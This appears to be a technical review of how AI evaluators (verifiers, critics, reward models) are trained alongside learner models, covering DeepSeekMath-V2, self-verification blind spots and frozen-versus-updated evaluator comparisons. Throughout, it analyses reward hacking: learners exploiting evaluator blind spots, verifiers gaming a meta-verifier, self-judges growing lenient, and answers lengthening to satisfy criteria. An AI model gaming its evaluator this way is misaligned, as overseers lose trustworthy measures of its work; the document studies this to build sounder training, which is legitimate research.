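The fourth update made the learner worse on the benchmark, yet the reward model still preferred the new answers 57.7% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error is about one point, so sampling noise doesn't explain this preference. The 60% threshold stopped training in time. A 50% threshold, which would seem natural, would have accepted the worse answers as examples of better ones. The researchers chose 60% with the first update's 63.5% in mind, and a different learner or reward model might need another value.

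EvoLM has weaker protection against this error. The gap of at least 20 steps makes it more likely that two answers differ in quality, but doesn't show which is better. Because the model writes the criteria from the question alone, it can't tailor them to one pair, but it can still learn to write criteria that distinguish new answers from old ones in general. The frozen judge doesn't prevent this, because it applies a criterion about summaries as faithfully as one about correctness.

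Li and colleagues tested two other sources of labels, neither of which depends on time. In one, the model guesses which question an answer was written for, then answers the question it guessed, and this second answer is labeled as worse. In the other, an answer written with access to the criteria is labeled as better than one written without them. The learner averaged 68.6% with each source, compared with 69.3% for the main version, so dropping the assumption about time would lower the average only slightly. The second source is circular in its own way, because it assumes that following the criteria improves an answer.

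A developer who keeps the time-based labels can test them before each update of the evaluator by comparing a sample of later answers with earlier ones, using human judges or an answer key and leaving out ties. With 400 untied pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so if the later answers were judged better in only 45% of pairs, the developer would have good reason to discard the labels.

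## One model in both roles, and evaluators checked by other evaluators

Labels based on time fail when later answers are worse. Another way to label answers without people is to have the evaluator examine each one many times and then check what it found. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs, in the most fully documented loop of its kind in a large model. Proofs need an evaluator because many have no final number to compare with an answer key, and a flawed argument can still end in the right number.

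### Rewarding the right score for the right reasons

The evaluator, which the paper calls a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scores 0. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and mathematicians scored a random sample of them. The verifier then trained with the reward

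reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

where format is 1 if the analysis has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

This formula checks only the score. If a proof deserves 0 because its induction step fails, the verifier can earn the full reward by scoring it 0 and objecting to a lemma that is perfectly correct. To close this loophole, mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and a second evaluator, the meta-verifier, learned from their grades. It checks whether the faults in an analysis exist and justify the score. Its own grade of 0, 0.5 or 1 became a third factor:

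reward = format × score accuracy × analysis quality

The table applies this to a proof with one small gap, which the experts scored 0.5.

| Verifier's analysis | Score accuracy | Analysis quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the gap, scores 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the gap and an invented fault, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only an invented fault, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds no fault, scores 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

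The last row gets full marks for quality because the meta-verifier is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. The meta-verifier therefore guards against invented faults, but only the expert's score can penalise missed ones. The new factor also makes the verifier a little more lenient. On this proof, reporting nothing gives a reward of 0.5, so naming a doubtful fault raises the expected reward only if the fault is more likely real than not.

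On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 and the scores stayed as accurate as before, so the extra leniency did no visible harm. But the meta-verifier supplied both the quality figures and the training reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) provides a more independent test, with expert labels on 94 held-out proofs. A 35-billion-parameter verifier rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs when rewarded only for its verdicts, and 72.1% when also rewarded for its reasons. The improvement supports DeepSeek's approach, but it amounts to fewer than five proofs. The meta-verifier's task was also easier in this test, because it could compare each analysis with one written by an expert.

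### A learner that grades its own proofs

DeepSeek's learner starts from the verifier's weights. It writes a proof, then an analysis and a score in the verifier's format. Before the researchers trained this skill, the learner tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them. Its reward is

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment)

The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment term is the product of two values. The first is how closely the learner's score for its own proof matches the verifier's score, and the second is the meta-verification grade for the learner's analysis.

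A learner that writes a worthless proof and admits it earns a reward of 0.24, while one that claims the same proof is perfect earns nothing. A correct proof earns at least 0.76 even if the learner misjudges it, so writing a bad proof and admitting it is never the better strategy.

However, a self-assessment counts as accurate here if it agrees with the verifier. Suppose the verifier misses a gap in a proof and scores the proof 1. If the learner also scores it 1, it receives the full reward. If the learner points out the gap and scores the proof 0.5, it receives at most 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.88. The learner therefore loses reward for reporting errors that the verifier missed.

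The researchers train the two roles in turn. After each round, they fine-tune on selected outputs to combine both skills in one set of weights, and the next round's verifier starts from those weights.

### Labels from repeated checking

Better proofs have subtler errors, which take people longer to find. The researchers first gave their human graders several of the verifier's analyses of each proof as a guide. They then automated the whole job:

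1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model writes m meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis has a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

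The paper doesn't give values for n, m and k, so this example uses 8, 5 and 2. A proof handles even numbers correctly but omits the odd ones. Five of the eight analyses find no errors and score it 1. One criticizes the notation and scores it 0.5. Two identify the missing case and score it 0, and the meta-verifications support them by four to one and three to two. The proof gets a 0, although most of the analyses scored it 1. If the meta-verifications had supported only one of the two analyses that scored it 0, the proof would have gone to an expert or been dropped.

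Letting a minority of checks decide makes sense because a single check rarely notices a subtle error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) tested two ways of combining repeated checks on 300 graded olympiad proofs. Majority voting was hardly better than a single check, however many checks it used, but rejecting a proof if any check found an error kept improving as more checks were added. DeepSeek's rule is a more cautious version of the second method, since the meta-verifications filter out false alarms.

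In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced human labels. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figures.

### What all the analyses miss

High average agreement could hide a serious weakness, because the wrong labels are not spread evenly. Suppose every flawed proof gets 32 independent analyses, two valid reports of an error are enough to label it flawed, and the meta-verifications are always right. Whether the label is correct then depends on how easily the verifier notices the error.

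| Chance that one analysis finds the error | Labelled flawed | Discarded or sent to an expert | Labelled perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 48% | 33% | 19% |
| 1% | 4% | 23% | 72% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Errors that the verifier detects one time in five nearly always get the right label, and training on those labels should make the verifier detect them more often. A model can learn from its own judgments in this way because many attempts together are better than one, as with majority voting on final answers. But an error that the verifier detects one time in a hundred usually enters the training data as part of a proof labeled perfect. Retraining then makes the verifier even less likely to flag the error, and the learner gets a full score for repeating it. The loop gain is probably below one for the first kind of error and may be above one for the second.

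Meta-verification can't help with the second kind, because it examines only faults that some analysis has reported. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes the same danger in a different system, where a cheap model trains on its own accepted answers. The paper adds that the verifier's blind spot should grow as the learner improves, even if the two models have nothing in common, because a stronger model's errors are harder to detect.

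A different method of checking can catch at least some errors that repeating the same check misses. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested three ordinary checking pipelines on 21 research-level proofs, three times each. All three pipelines repeatedly accepted some of the same invalid proofs, so random variation between runs doesn't explain these errors. A stricter procedure, which audited each step and each cited theorem, found the flaw in all ten invalid proofs and confirmed eight of the eleven valid ones.

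The verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* gives a rough measure of the problem. A single check rejected 77% of invalid proofs. Requiring a proof to pass eight checks raised this to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the checks had been independent, almost no invalid proofs would have passed all eight, but 15% did.

*QED* (2026), a system of agents that writes proofs for open research problems, had better results. Its verifier, based on GPT-5.5, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields agreed with all 17 verdicts. With only 17 acceptances, the true rate of flawed proofs among those the verifier accepts could still be as high as 16%. A learner trained for many rounds to satisfy the same verifier would also be a harder test of it.

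### Which results came from human graders

DeepSeek's own verifier graded some of the published results, and mathematicians graded the others.

| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 problems at the level of China's national school league | DeepSeek's verifier | Higher scores than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas |
| 31 shortlisted problems for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | DeepSeek's verifier | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs up to seven times |
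| IMO 2025 | Mathematicians | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | Mathematicians | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | Mathematicians | 118 points out of 120; the best human entrant had 90 |

The first two rows are weak evidence because the learner had been trained to score well with earlier versions of this verifier, and the rival models hadn't. The verifier also graded these proofs by majority vote, which lets through any error that most analyses miss.

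The human grades are an outside measure of the proofs, and they are excellent. They are also evidence about the verifier. In these contests, the model kept a pool of 64 proofs per problem, checked each proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The proofs of the 20 problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks. On the problems it didn't solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own work. So, at least on hard contest problems, the verifier's approval was strong evidence that a proof was correct, even after several rounds of training partly on its own labels.

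But the grades are for the finished system, which used a great deal of computation when answering. Shao and colleagues don't compare it with a version trained on human labels throughout, or one trained against a frozen verifier, so we can't tell how much the automatic labels contributed. DeepSeek reused the techniques in a general-purpose model, V3.2-Speciale, which reached the gold-medal thresholds of IMO 2025 and CMO 2025, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

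### One set of weights for both jobs

DeepSeekMath-V2 separates its two roles during training and merges them afterwards. The company's next generation dropped the separation. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* describes using the model being trained as its own generative reward model. The model scores answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as answer. The developers say that the model's reasoning ability carries over into its judgments, which makes the scoring "highly robust", and that the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

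Both claims are plausible, but the report's account of the method gives no evidence for them. It includes no ablation, such as the same training with a separate evaluator, and no measurement of drift. The released model's benchmark results can't provide that evidence either. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single student model to match the outputs of more than ten of them, so a weakness in one specialist's judging would be hard to trace from the student's results.

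*AdvancedMathBench* independently tested the released model as a judge. On 888 proofs with expert labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 78.1% of the valid proofs and rejected 70.6% of the invalid ones. The second figure fell to 55.8% when its reasons also had to be right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still had the best overall result among the 11 models tested, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.5. But it accepted about three in ten invalid proofs, which would give a model trained against it many errors to exploit.

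Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, published more detail about a smaller system of the same type. They call the two roles "player" and "referee", and one model with 7 or 8 billion parameters learns both. Each training batch mixes three sorts of task:

- Mathematics and coding problems, where a rule checks the answer.
- Sets of answers with a known order of preference. The model scores the answers, and its reward is the share of pairs it puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. If it ranks three answers correctly except for swapping the last two, it earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33.
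- Open-ended requests. The model writes eight answers, scores all eight in a single reply, and trains on those scores.

The open-ended requests join only after 100 steps, when the referee has had some practice. From then on the preference data keep anchoring it.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the joint model scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.2 for a learner trained against a frozen generative reward model. It also scored an average of three points higher on mathematics. With Qwen3-8B, the lead on AlpacaEval was similar, but the mathematics results were nearly equal. With Llama 3.1, the standard model collapsed, and the method worked only on a version with extra training in reasoning.

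RewardBench scores show where the referee's skill came from.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Frozen reward model, preference data only | 83.6 |
| Joint model without open-ended requests | 85.2 |
| Joint model without reasoning problems | 84.7 |
| Joint model without preference data | 62.4 |

The paper presents 85.2 as the joint model's RewardBench score, but that version was trained without open-ended requests, so it never learned from its own scores. The result shows that solving problems with known answers helps a model judge, but it doesn't show that self-scoring helps. The paper gives no RewardBench score for the full mixture. Without preference data, the evaluator scored only about five points higher than the untrained model, so human judgments were essential here even though the method removes the separate reward model.

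### Shared skill and shared blind spots

The main argument for shared weights is that a model judges a task better as it gets better at doing it. Among the 11 models in *AdvancedMathBench*, those that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Proof-writing skill had a correlation of only 0.21 with overall judging, because some strong provers, especially GPT-5.5, also rejected many valid proofs over trivial omissions. A model that learns to write better proofs may therefore become stricter without judging better overall.

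A model can also catch its own errors. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that this is possible because a checker can focus on a single claim, compare several attempts that disagree, and look up or recompute a specific fact. These advantages come from new information or a narrower task, so a checker that simply repeats the original reasoning has none of them.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. The models didn't know which model had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after the researchers allowed for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were. Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the question again didn't help much, since it repeated the same mistake 79%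 of the time.

The problem extends to related models and may worsen as models become more capable. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. Filtering answers through a verifier helped most when the verifier came from another model family and least when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or models in the same family. One explanation that doesn't involve favoritism is that strong models already check their work while solving, so the remaining errors are ones they can't detect. *Hard2Verify* (2025) similarly found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions.

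A separate copy of the same model would share these blind spots too. Sharing weights during training adds the risk that the judge becomes more lenient, as happened in *Soft-SVeRL*, where the model came to approve almost everything. The researchers stabilised it with labelled examples, replayed judgments, repeated votes and a penalty for approving answers that had failed. The model's IFEval score then rose from 73.9% to 77.0% in 100 steps. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge for 200 steps produced no gain. With separate, much stronger judges, the model being trained reached 84% or 85% in 500 steps, but those runs differ in too many ways to show how much sharing weights reduces the gain.

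Chen and Pan (2026) isolated that drawback in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, using images instead of text. Their model draws a picture and then scores how well it fits the request. They trained it five times with a judge that shared the model's changing weights and five times with a frozen judge.

| | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GenEval, a test of whether images match requests | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
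| Judge's ability to rank a good image above a bad one, start → end | 81% → 81% | 81% → 63% |

No gradient ran from the reward into the judge, so the shared judge got worse only as a side effect of training the learner. Yet most of the damage to the images also occurred with the frozen judge, because the learner had found weaknesses the judge already had. By these figures, sharing weights makes reward hacking worse but isn't its main cause. That may be why separating the two roles made no difference to EvoLM's learner.

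Chen and Pan also tried updating the frozen judge on its own labels. Its agreement with outside scorers recovered after each update, but to a lower peak each time, falling from 0.50 in the first of five rounds to 0.19 in the last. They didn't filter the labels with anything like DeepSeek's repeated analyses and meta-verification, so the result doesn't transfer directly to DeepSeek's method, but it shows the kind of decline those filters have to prevent.

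The remedy that worked was to freeze the judge after 250 steps and send about one image in 16 to the outside scorers. These were mainly images on which the frozen judge and the learner's current weights disagreed. This worked better than having the outside scorers judge every image. For proofs, the outside scorers could be mathematicians who grade a small sample in every round. The sample would have to include proofs in which no analysis found a fault, since an error that every version of the verifier misses causes no disagreement.

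## Does training the evaluator help? Comparisons with a frozen one

Chen and Pan's image model lost less quality with a frozen judge than with one that changed alongside it. Several studies of language models have found the opposite, and others got good results without updating the evaluator. The findings differ partly because the studies made different comparisons.

### What a fair comparison needs

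Suppose a learner reaches 50% accuracy with an untrained, frozen evaluator and 60% with one that trains alongside it. The gain may come from updating the evaluator as the learner changes, or just from giving the evaluator some training. A third run can separate these explanations by using an evaluator trained beforehand on the same labels and then frozen. If the learner reaches 58% in that run, the initial training accounts for eight of the ten points gained, and updating the evaluator alongside the learner accounts for the other two.

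A fair comparison also meets four conditions:

- The evaluators start from the same weights, and those that train use the same labels. If only the updated one learns from an answer key, the key may deserve the credit.
- Every run gets the same compute, including the compute for the evaluator's own text and updates.
- An outside measure decides the result.
- The runs continue past the point where the learner hacks the frozen evaluator. That can take under 50 steps, as with Wang's smaller learner, or more than 700, as in some of Liu and colleagues' runs.

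Single runs are also noisy, so a gap of one or two points, like the spread between *RL Tango*'s runs, means little without several repeats.

If the learner and the evaluator share one set of weights, training the evaluator also trains the learner. Dropping the evaluator's training then removes the learner's practice at judging as well as the up-to-date evaluator. Researchers could control for this by training the model to judge in both runs and using a frozen copy to score outputs in one of them.

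### Critics that learn with the agent

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on four tasks: shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), household chores in a text game (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and answering questions by searching (DeepSearch). In its method, ECHO, the agent makes an attempt and the environment scores it. A second model, the critic, reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques, each with one or two suggestions. For each critique, the agent then makes a new attempt with that critique in its prompt.

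The agent's reward is the environment's score for the new attempt. The critic's reward depends on the improvement, with scores running from 0 to 1:

reward = ln((1.1 − old score) ÷ (1.1 − new score))

A critique that raises the score from 0.9 to 0.95 receives a reward of 0.29, while one that raises it from 0.1 to 0.15 receives only 0.05. All eight critiques concern the same first attempt, so subtracting the group's mean in GRPO cancels the old score. In practice, the critic learns to write whatever advice leads to the highest new score. It is trained toward the same goal as the agent, but both rewards are based on the environment's score.

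The researchers then froze the critic and left everything else unchanged. Scores fell on all four tasks for both models. The average drop, calculated from the individual scores, was 6.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 8.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, although the paper reports 9.25 for the Qwen3 model.

Freezing the critic hurt most on SciWorld, where the smaller model's score fell from 82.9 to 68.6, below the 79.1 it reached with ordinary GRPO and no critic. The larger model showed the same pattern. A critic can therefore do harm even when the environment supplies the true reward. The agent is trained only on its second attempts, so poor advice affects every example it learns from. Still, the frozen critic beat having no critic in five of the eight combinations of task and model.

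The frozen critic appears to have been the same untrained model that the agent started from. Before training, the smaller model scored 6.1 on WebShop, 0.3 on ALFWorld and 4.5 on SciWorld, so it had little basis for advising the agent. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of teaching the critic the task from the effect of updating it as the agent changes.

Some of the paper's evidence does suggest that co-training helps the critic keep up with the agent. On WebShop, the run with the frozen critic did well early, then slowed and fell behind, as expected if a frozen critic becomes less useful as the agent changes. The co-trained critic's advice also changed with the agent. The share of its WebShop critiques that identified a precise error rose from 13% early in training to 42% late, while the share that gave general advice fell from 62% to 9%. Early in training, a critique raised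 the WebShop score by 5.7 points more than simply trying again did, and late in training the difference was 7.3 points.

On ALFWorld and SciWorld, however, ECHO performed about as well as ordinary GRPO at first and better later. Li and colleagues suggest that the critic needed time to learn which advice is useful there, which a frozen critic can't do. Measuring the frozen critic's advice at each stage, as they did for the co-trained critic, would show how much less useful that advice became.

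### Updating without true answers

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, tested updating in a loop with no answer key. One Qwen3 model writes solutions to mathematics problems and also verifies them, and the level of agreement among its answers determines what happens next:

- If at least 60% of the answers agree, the majority answer becomes the label, and the model also practises verifying against it.
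- If fewer than 40% agree, the model checks up to five candidate answers, eight times each. The most common candidate that passes more than half its checks becomes the label. If none passes, training skips the problem.
- In between, the majority answer becomes the label without a check.

The researchers chose this division because checking improved label accuracy by up to about five percentage points where agreement was low, but made little difference elsewhere. They also penalised the verifier more for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one.

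Freezing the verifier lowered results on all five benchmarks. On AIME 2025, it cut the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 18.2% to 9.8% and its chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts from 47.0% to 28.8%. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35% during training, while the updated verifier's fell.

The accuracy gap on AIME 2025 is about two and a half problems out of 30, but the results agree across benchmarks, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The frozen verifier also added very little. A version with no verifier, and without the method's bonus for varied answer lengths, reached 8.5% on the same test.

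This comparison also changes both the verifier's labels and the learner's training. The verifier and learner share weights, so updating the verifier gives the learner extra practice with the same mathematics. Better labels may therefore account for only part of the gain.

### Current answers or old ones

*V1* comes closest to isolating the effect of keeping the evaluator up to date with the model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes programs and compares them in pairs, and test cases supply the rewards for both jobs. In one version, the model learned to judge using programs it had just written. In the other, it learned from eight programs per problem that it had written before training began. Both versions trained the evaluator against the same test cases and differed only in the age of the programs.

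At test time, each model wrote 16 programs per problem and chose one through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The version trained on current programs did better on all three coding benchmarks, which is good evidence that staleness matters. But the score depends on how well the model writes programs as well as how well it chooses among them, so better judging may not explain the whole gain. The evaluator also never supplied the learner's reward, so the comparison can't show whether updating the evaluator prevents reward hacking.

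The same study also compared the co-trained model with one that only practised writing programs, which indicates how much judging practice can help. Both models produced eight outputs per problem during training, but four of the co-trained model's outputs were programs and four were judgments. The co-trained model's first-attempt accuracy was higher by 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. If judging practice has a similar effect in mathematics, it could explain much of what the model in the previous study lost when its verifier was frozen.

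Training the evaluator also created a problem that a frozen one doesn't have. The model tended to give every program a middling score, which avoided large errors but separated the programs no better than chance. To prevent this, the researchers had to withhold the reward for any score more than 0.2 from the correct value of 0 or 1.

### An evaluator trained first and then frozen

Wu and Raghunathan (2026) report something close to the missing third run in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. They observed that a model finds an error more easily when it can compare the attempt with a reference solution. They gave one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the solution and trained another copy, which didn't have it, to produce the same feedback. They also rewarded the second copy for correct verdicts.

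This training helped even when the learner didn't change. On hard mathematics problems, the learner reached 27.4% accuracy after up to 20 rounds of feedback and revision, compared with 20.6% with an untrained evaluator. Because the learner was fixed, the gain came entirely from improving the evaluator, not from keeping it matched to a changing learner. Training the evaluator only to give correct verdicts helped much less.

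The researchers then froze the evaluator and trained a learner with it. The learner wrote an answer, received feedback and revised, and was rewarded if its last answer matched the true one. They started from a learner that ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving. The accuracy of its first attempts, made without any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same additional compute brought no improvement.

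However, most of that gain didn't depend on the trained evaluator. In another run, the learner gave itself feedback, so the evaluator changed as the learner did. Averaged over both sets of problems, the learner's first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% when the evaluator was frozen. The gap was larger after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 39.4% with self-feedback and 43.3% with the frozen evaluator.

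These two runs differ in more than whether the evaluator's weights were frozen, because only the frozen evaluator had learned from reference solutions. No run continued to update that evaluator after it was trained, so the study shows that a frozen evaluator can work well, but not whether updating it would have worked better.

### Twelve frozen evaluators

A developer can also replace a weak evaluator with a better ready-made one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve frozen evaluators that checked answers to medical, legal and financial questions against lists of weighted criteria. Three larger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, supplied the reference verdicts and graded the trained learners.

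On hard medical questions, the evaluators' accuracy against the references ranged from 52% to 85%, and their precision from 46% to 80%. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 learner scored 0.16 before training. It reached 0.34 with either Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate evaluator, or Gemma 4 26B, which had 79% accuracy and 74% precision. With an evaluator that had 65% accuracy and 57% precision, it reached 0.29, slightly higher than the 0.28 it reached with one that had 81% accuracy and 77% precision.

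Grading a thousand medical tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, although the larger model also used a more careful procedure. At these prices, using a better ready-made evaluator may be cheaper than training a weak one, so any practical comparison with co-training should include that option.

An evaluator that seems good enough can still make the learner worse. With Qwen3 8B as the evaluator, the 8-billion-parameter learner fell to 0.08, half its starting score, even though the evaluator had 77% accuracy and 70% precision. The two smaller learners also ended below their starting scores. Plesner and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. On a mix of hard and easier medical questions, a 4-billion-parameter learner started at 0.38, and only three of the eight evaluators with completed runs raised its score.

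The learners' answers also became much longer. Their average length grew from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900 on both, almost the 5,000-token limit. This happened with every evaluator, and by the end of training the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. The 96% came from a financial run with GPT-oss-120B as the evaluator. That evaluator had 90% accuracy and 82% precision, but its learner scored 0.38, while most others reached 0.45.

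The extra length may have added useful detail or just satisfied more criteria. The reference models' grades can't show which, because those models applied the same criteria and could also favor long answers, as the evaluators did. The study also has no updated evaluator and no runs repeated under controlled conditions. It shows that a frozen evaluator can produce a good learner, but not what updating the evaluator would have added.

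### Why the results differ

| Study | Task and learner's reward | Evaluator that didn't keep up | What else differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No More Stale Feedback* | Agent tasks; environment's score | Apparently an untrained critic | The frozen critic never learned the task | Updating did better on all four tasks |
| *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* | Mathematics; labels from votes and checks | Untrained verifier | The learner lost practice in judging | Updating did better on five benchmarks |
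| *V1* | Programming; test cases | Evaluator trained on old programs | Nothing in the training labels, but the test combined writing and choosing | Current programs did better on three benchmarks |
| Wu and Raghunathan | Mathematics; true answers | Evaluator trained first, then frozen | The live evaluator never learned from reference solutions | The frozen evaluator did better, by 1.4 points on first attempts |
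| Plesner and colleagues | Professional questions; evaluator's scores | Twelve ready-made models | Size, model family and skill; no updated evaluator | Eleven of twelve improved the largest learner on hard medical questions |

The quality of the initial evaluator explains much of the pattern. The two largest losses from freezing occurred when the evaluator was a small model that hadn't been trained to evaluate. Wu and Raghunathan's evaluator was already skilled when they froze it, and most of Plesner and colleagues' evaluators were larger than the learner. In RLME, even a frozen copy of the original learner worked about as well as a live one on easy school mathematics. A large gain over an untrained evaluator is therefore weak evidence that training has to continue throughout the run.

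Another way to limit the damage is to base the learner's reward on true answers, so that a wrong answer can't earn a high reward however highly the evaluator scores it. Wu and Raghunathan's learner had this protection, while the learner that relied on votes and checks did not. ECHO's agents also had it, but bad advice still hurt their performance, so the evaluator's quality still matters. For the protection to work, the true answer must determine the reward itself, not just appear in the evaluator's input as it did for Cooper's fixed reward model.

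Run length is harder to judge. Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps on medical questions and 50 on the others, and *V1* trained for 150. The study without true answers trained for about 440 steps, one pass through 14,000 problems in batches of 32. During that run, the accuracy of rewards from ordinary majority voting fell to about 40%, while the full method's stayed near 80%. The full method's advantage lasted past a failure that a shorter run might not have reached.

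Longer runs don't necessarily favour updating the evaluator, because an updated evaluator also has more time to fail, as RLME's did. A comparison can miss both a frozen evaluator going stale and an updated one collapsing if it stops at 100 steps or uses only each run's best checkpoint.

All three studies that favour updating the evaluator used tasks whose answers a program can check. The evidence on open-ended work is less direct. Huang et al. and Shi et al. got better chat results with updated reward models, but language models judged those results. Outside coding, EvoLM's trained criteria gave its learner no clear advantage over criteria from an untrained model.

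Plesner and colleagues' professional questions would suit a more direct test. Researchers could train Gemma 4 26B on a sample of expert verdicts, then freeze one copy and keep updating another on verdicts about its learner's latest answers. One learner would train against each copy, and a third against the original model. Giving both trained copies the same number of verdicts would keep the comparison fair. Doctors and lawyers could then grade the final answers without knowing which evaluator trained which learner.
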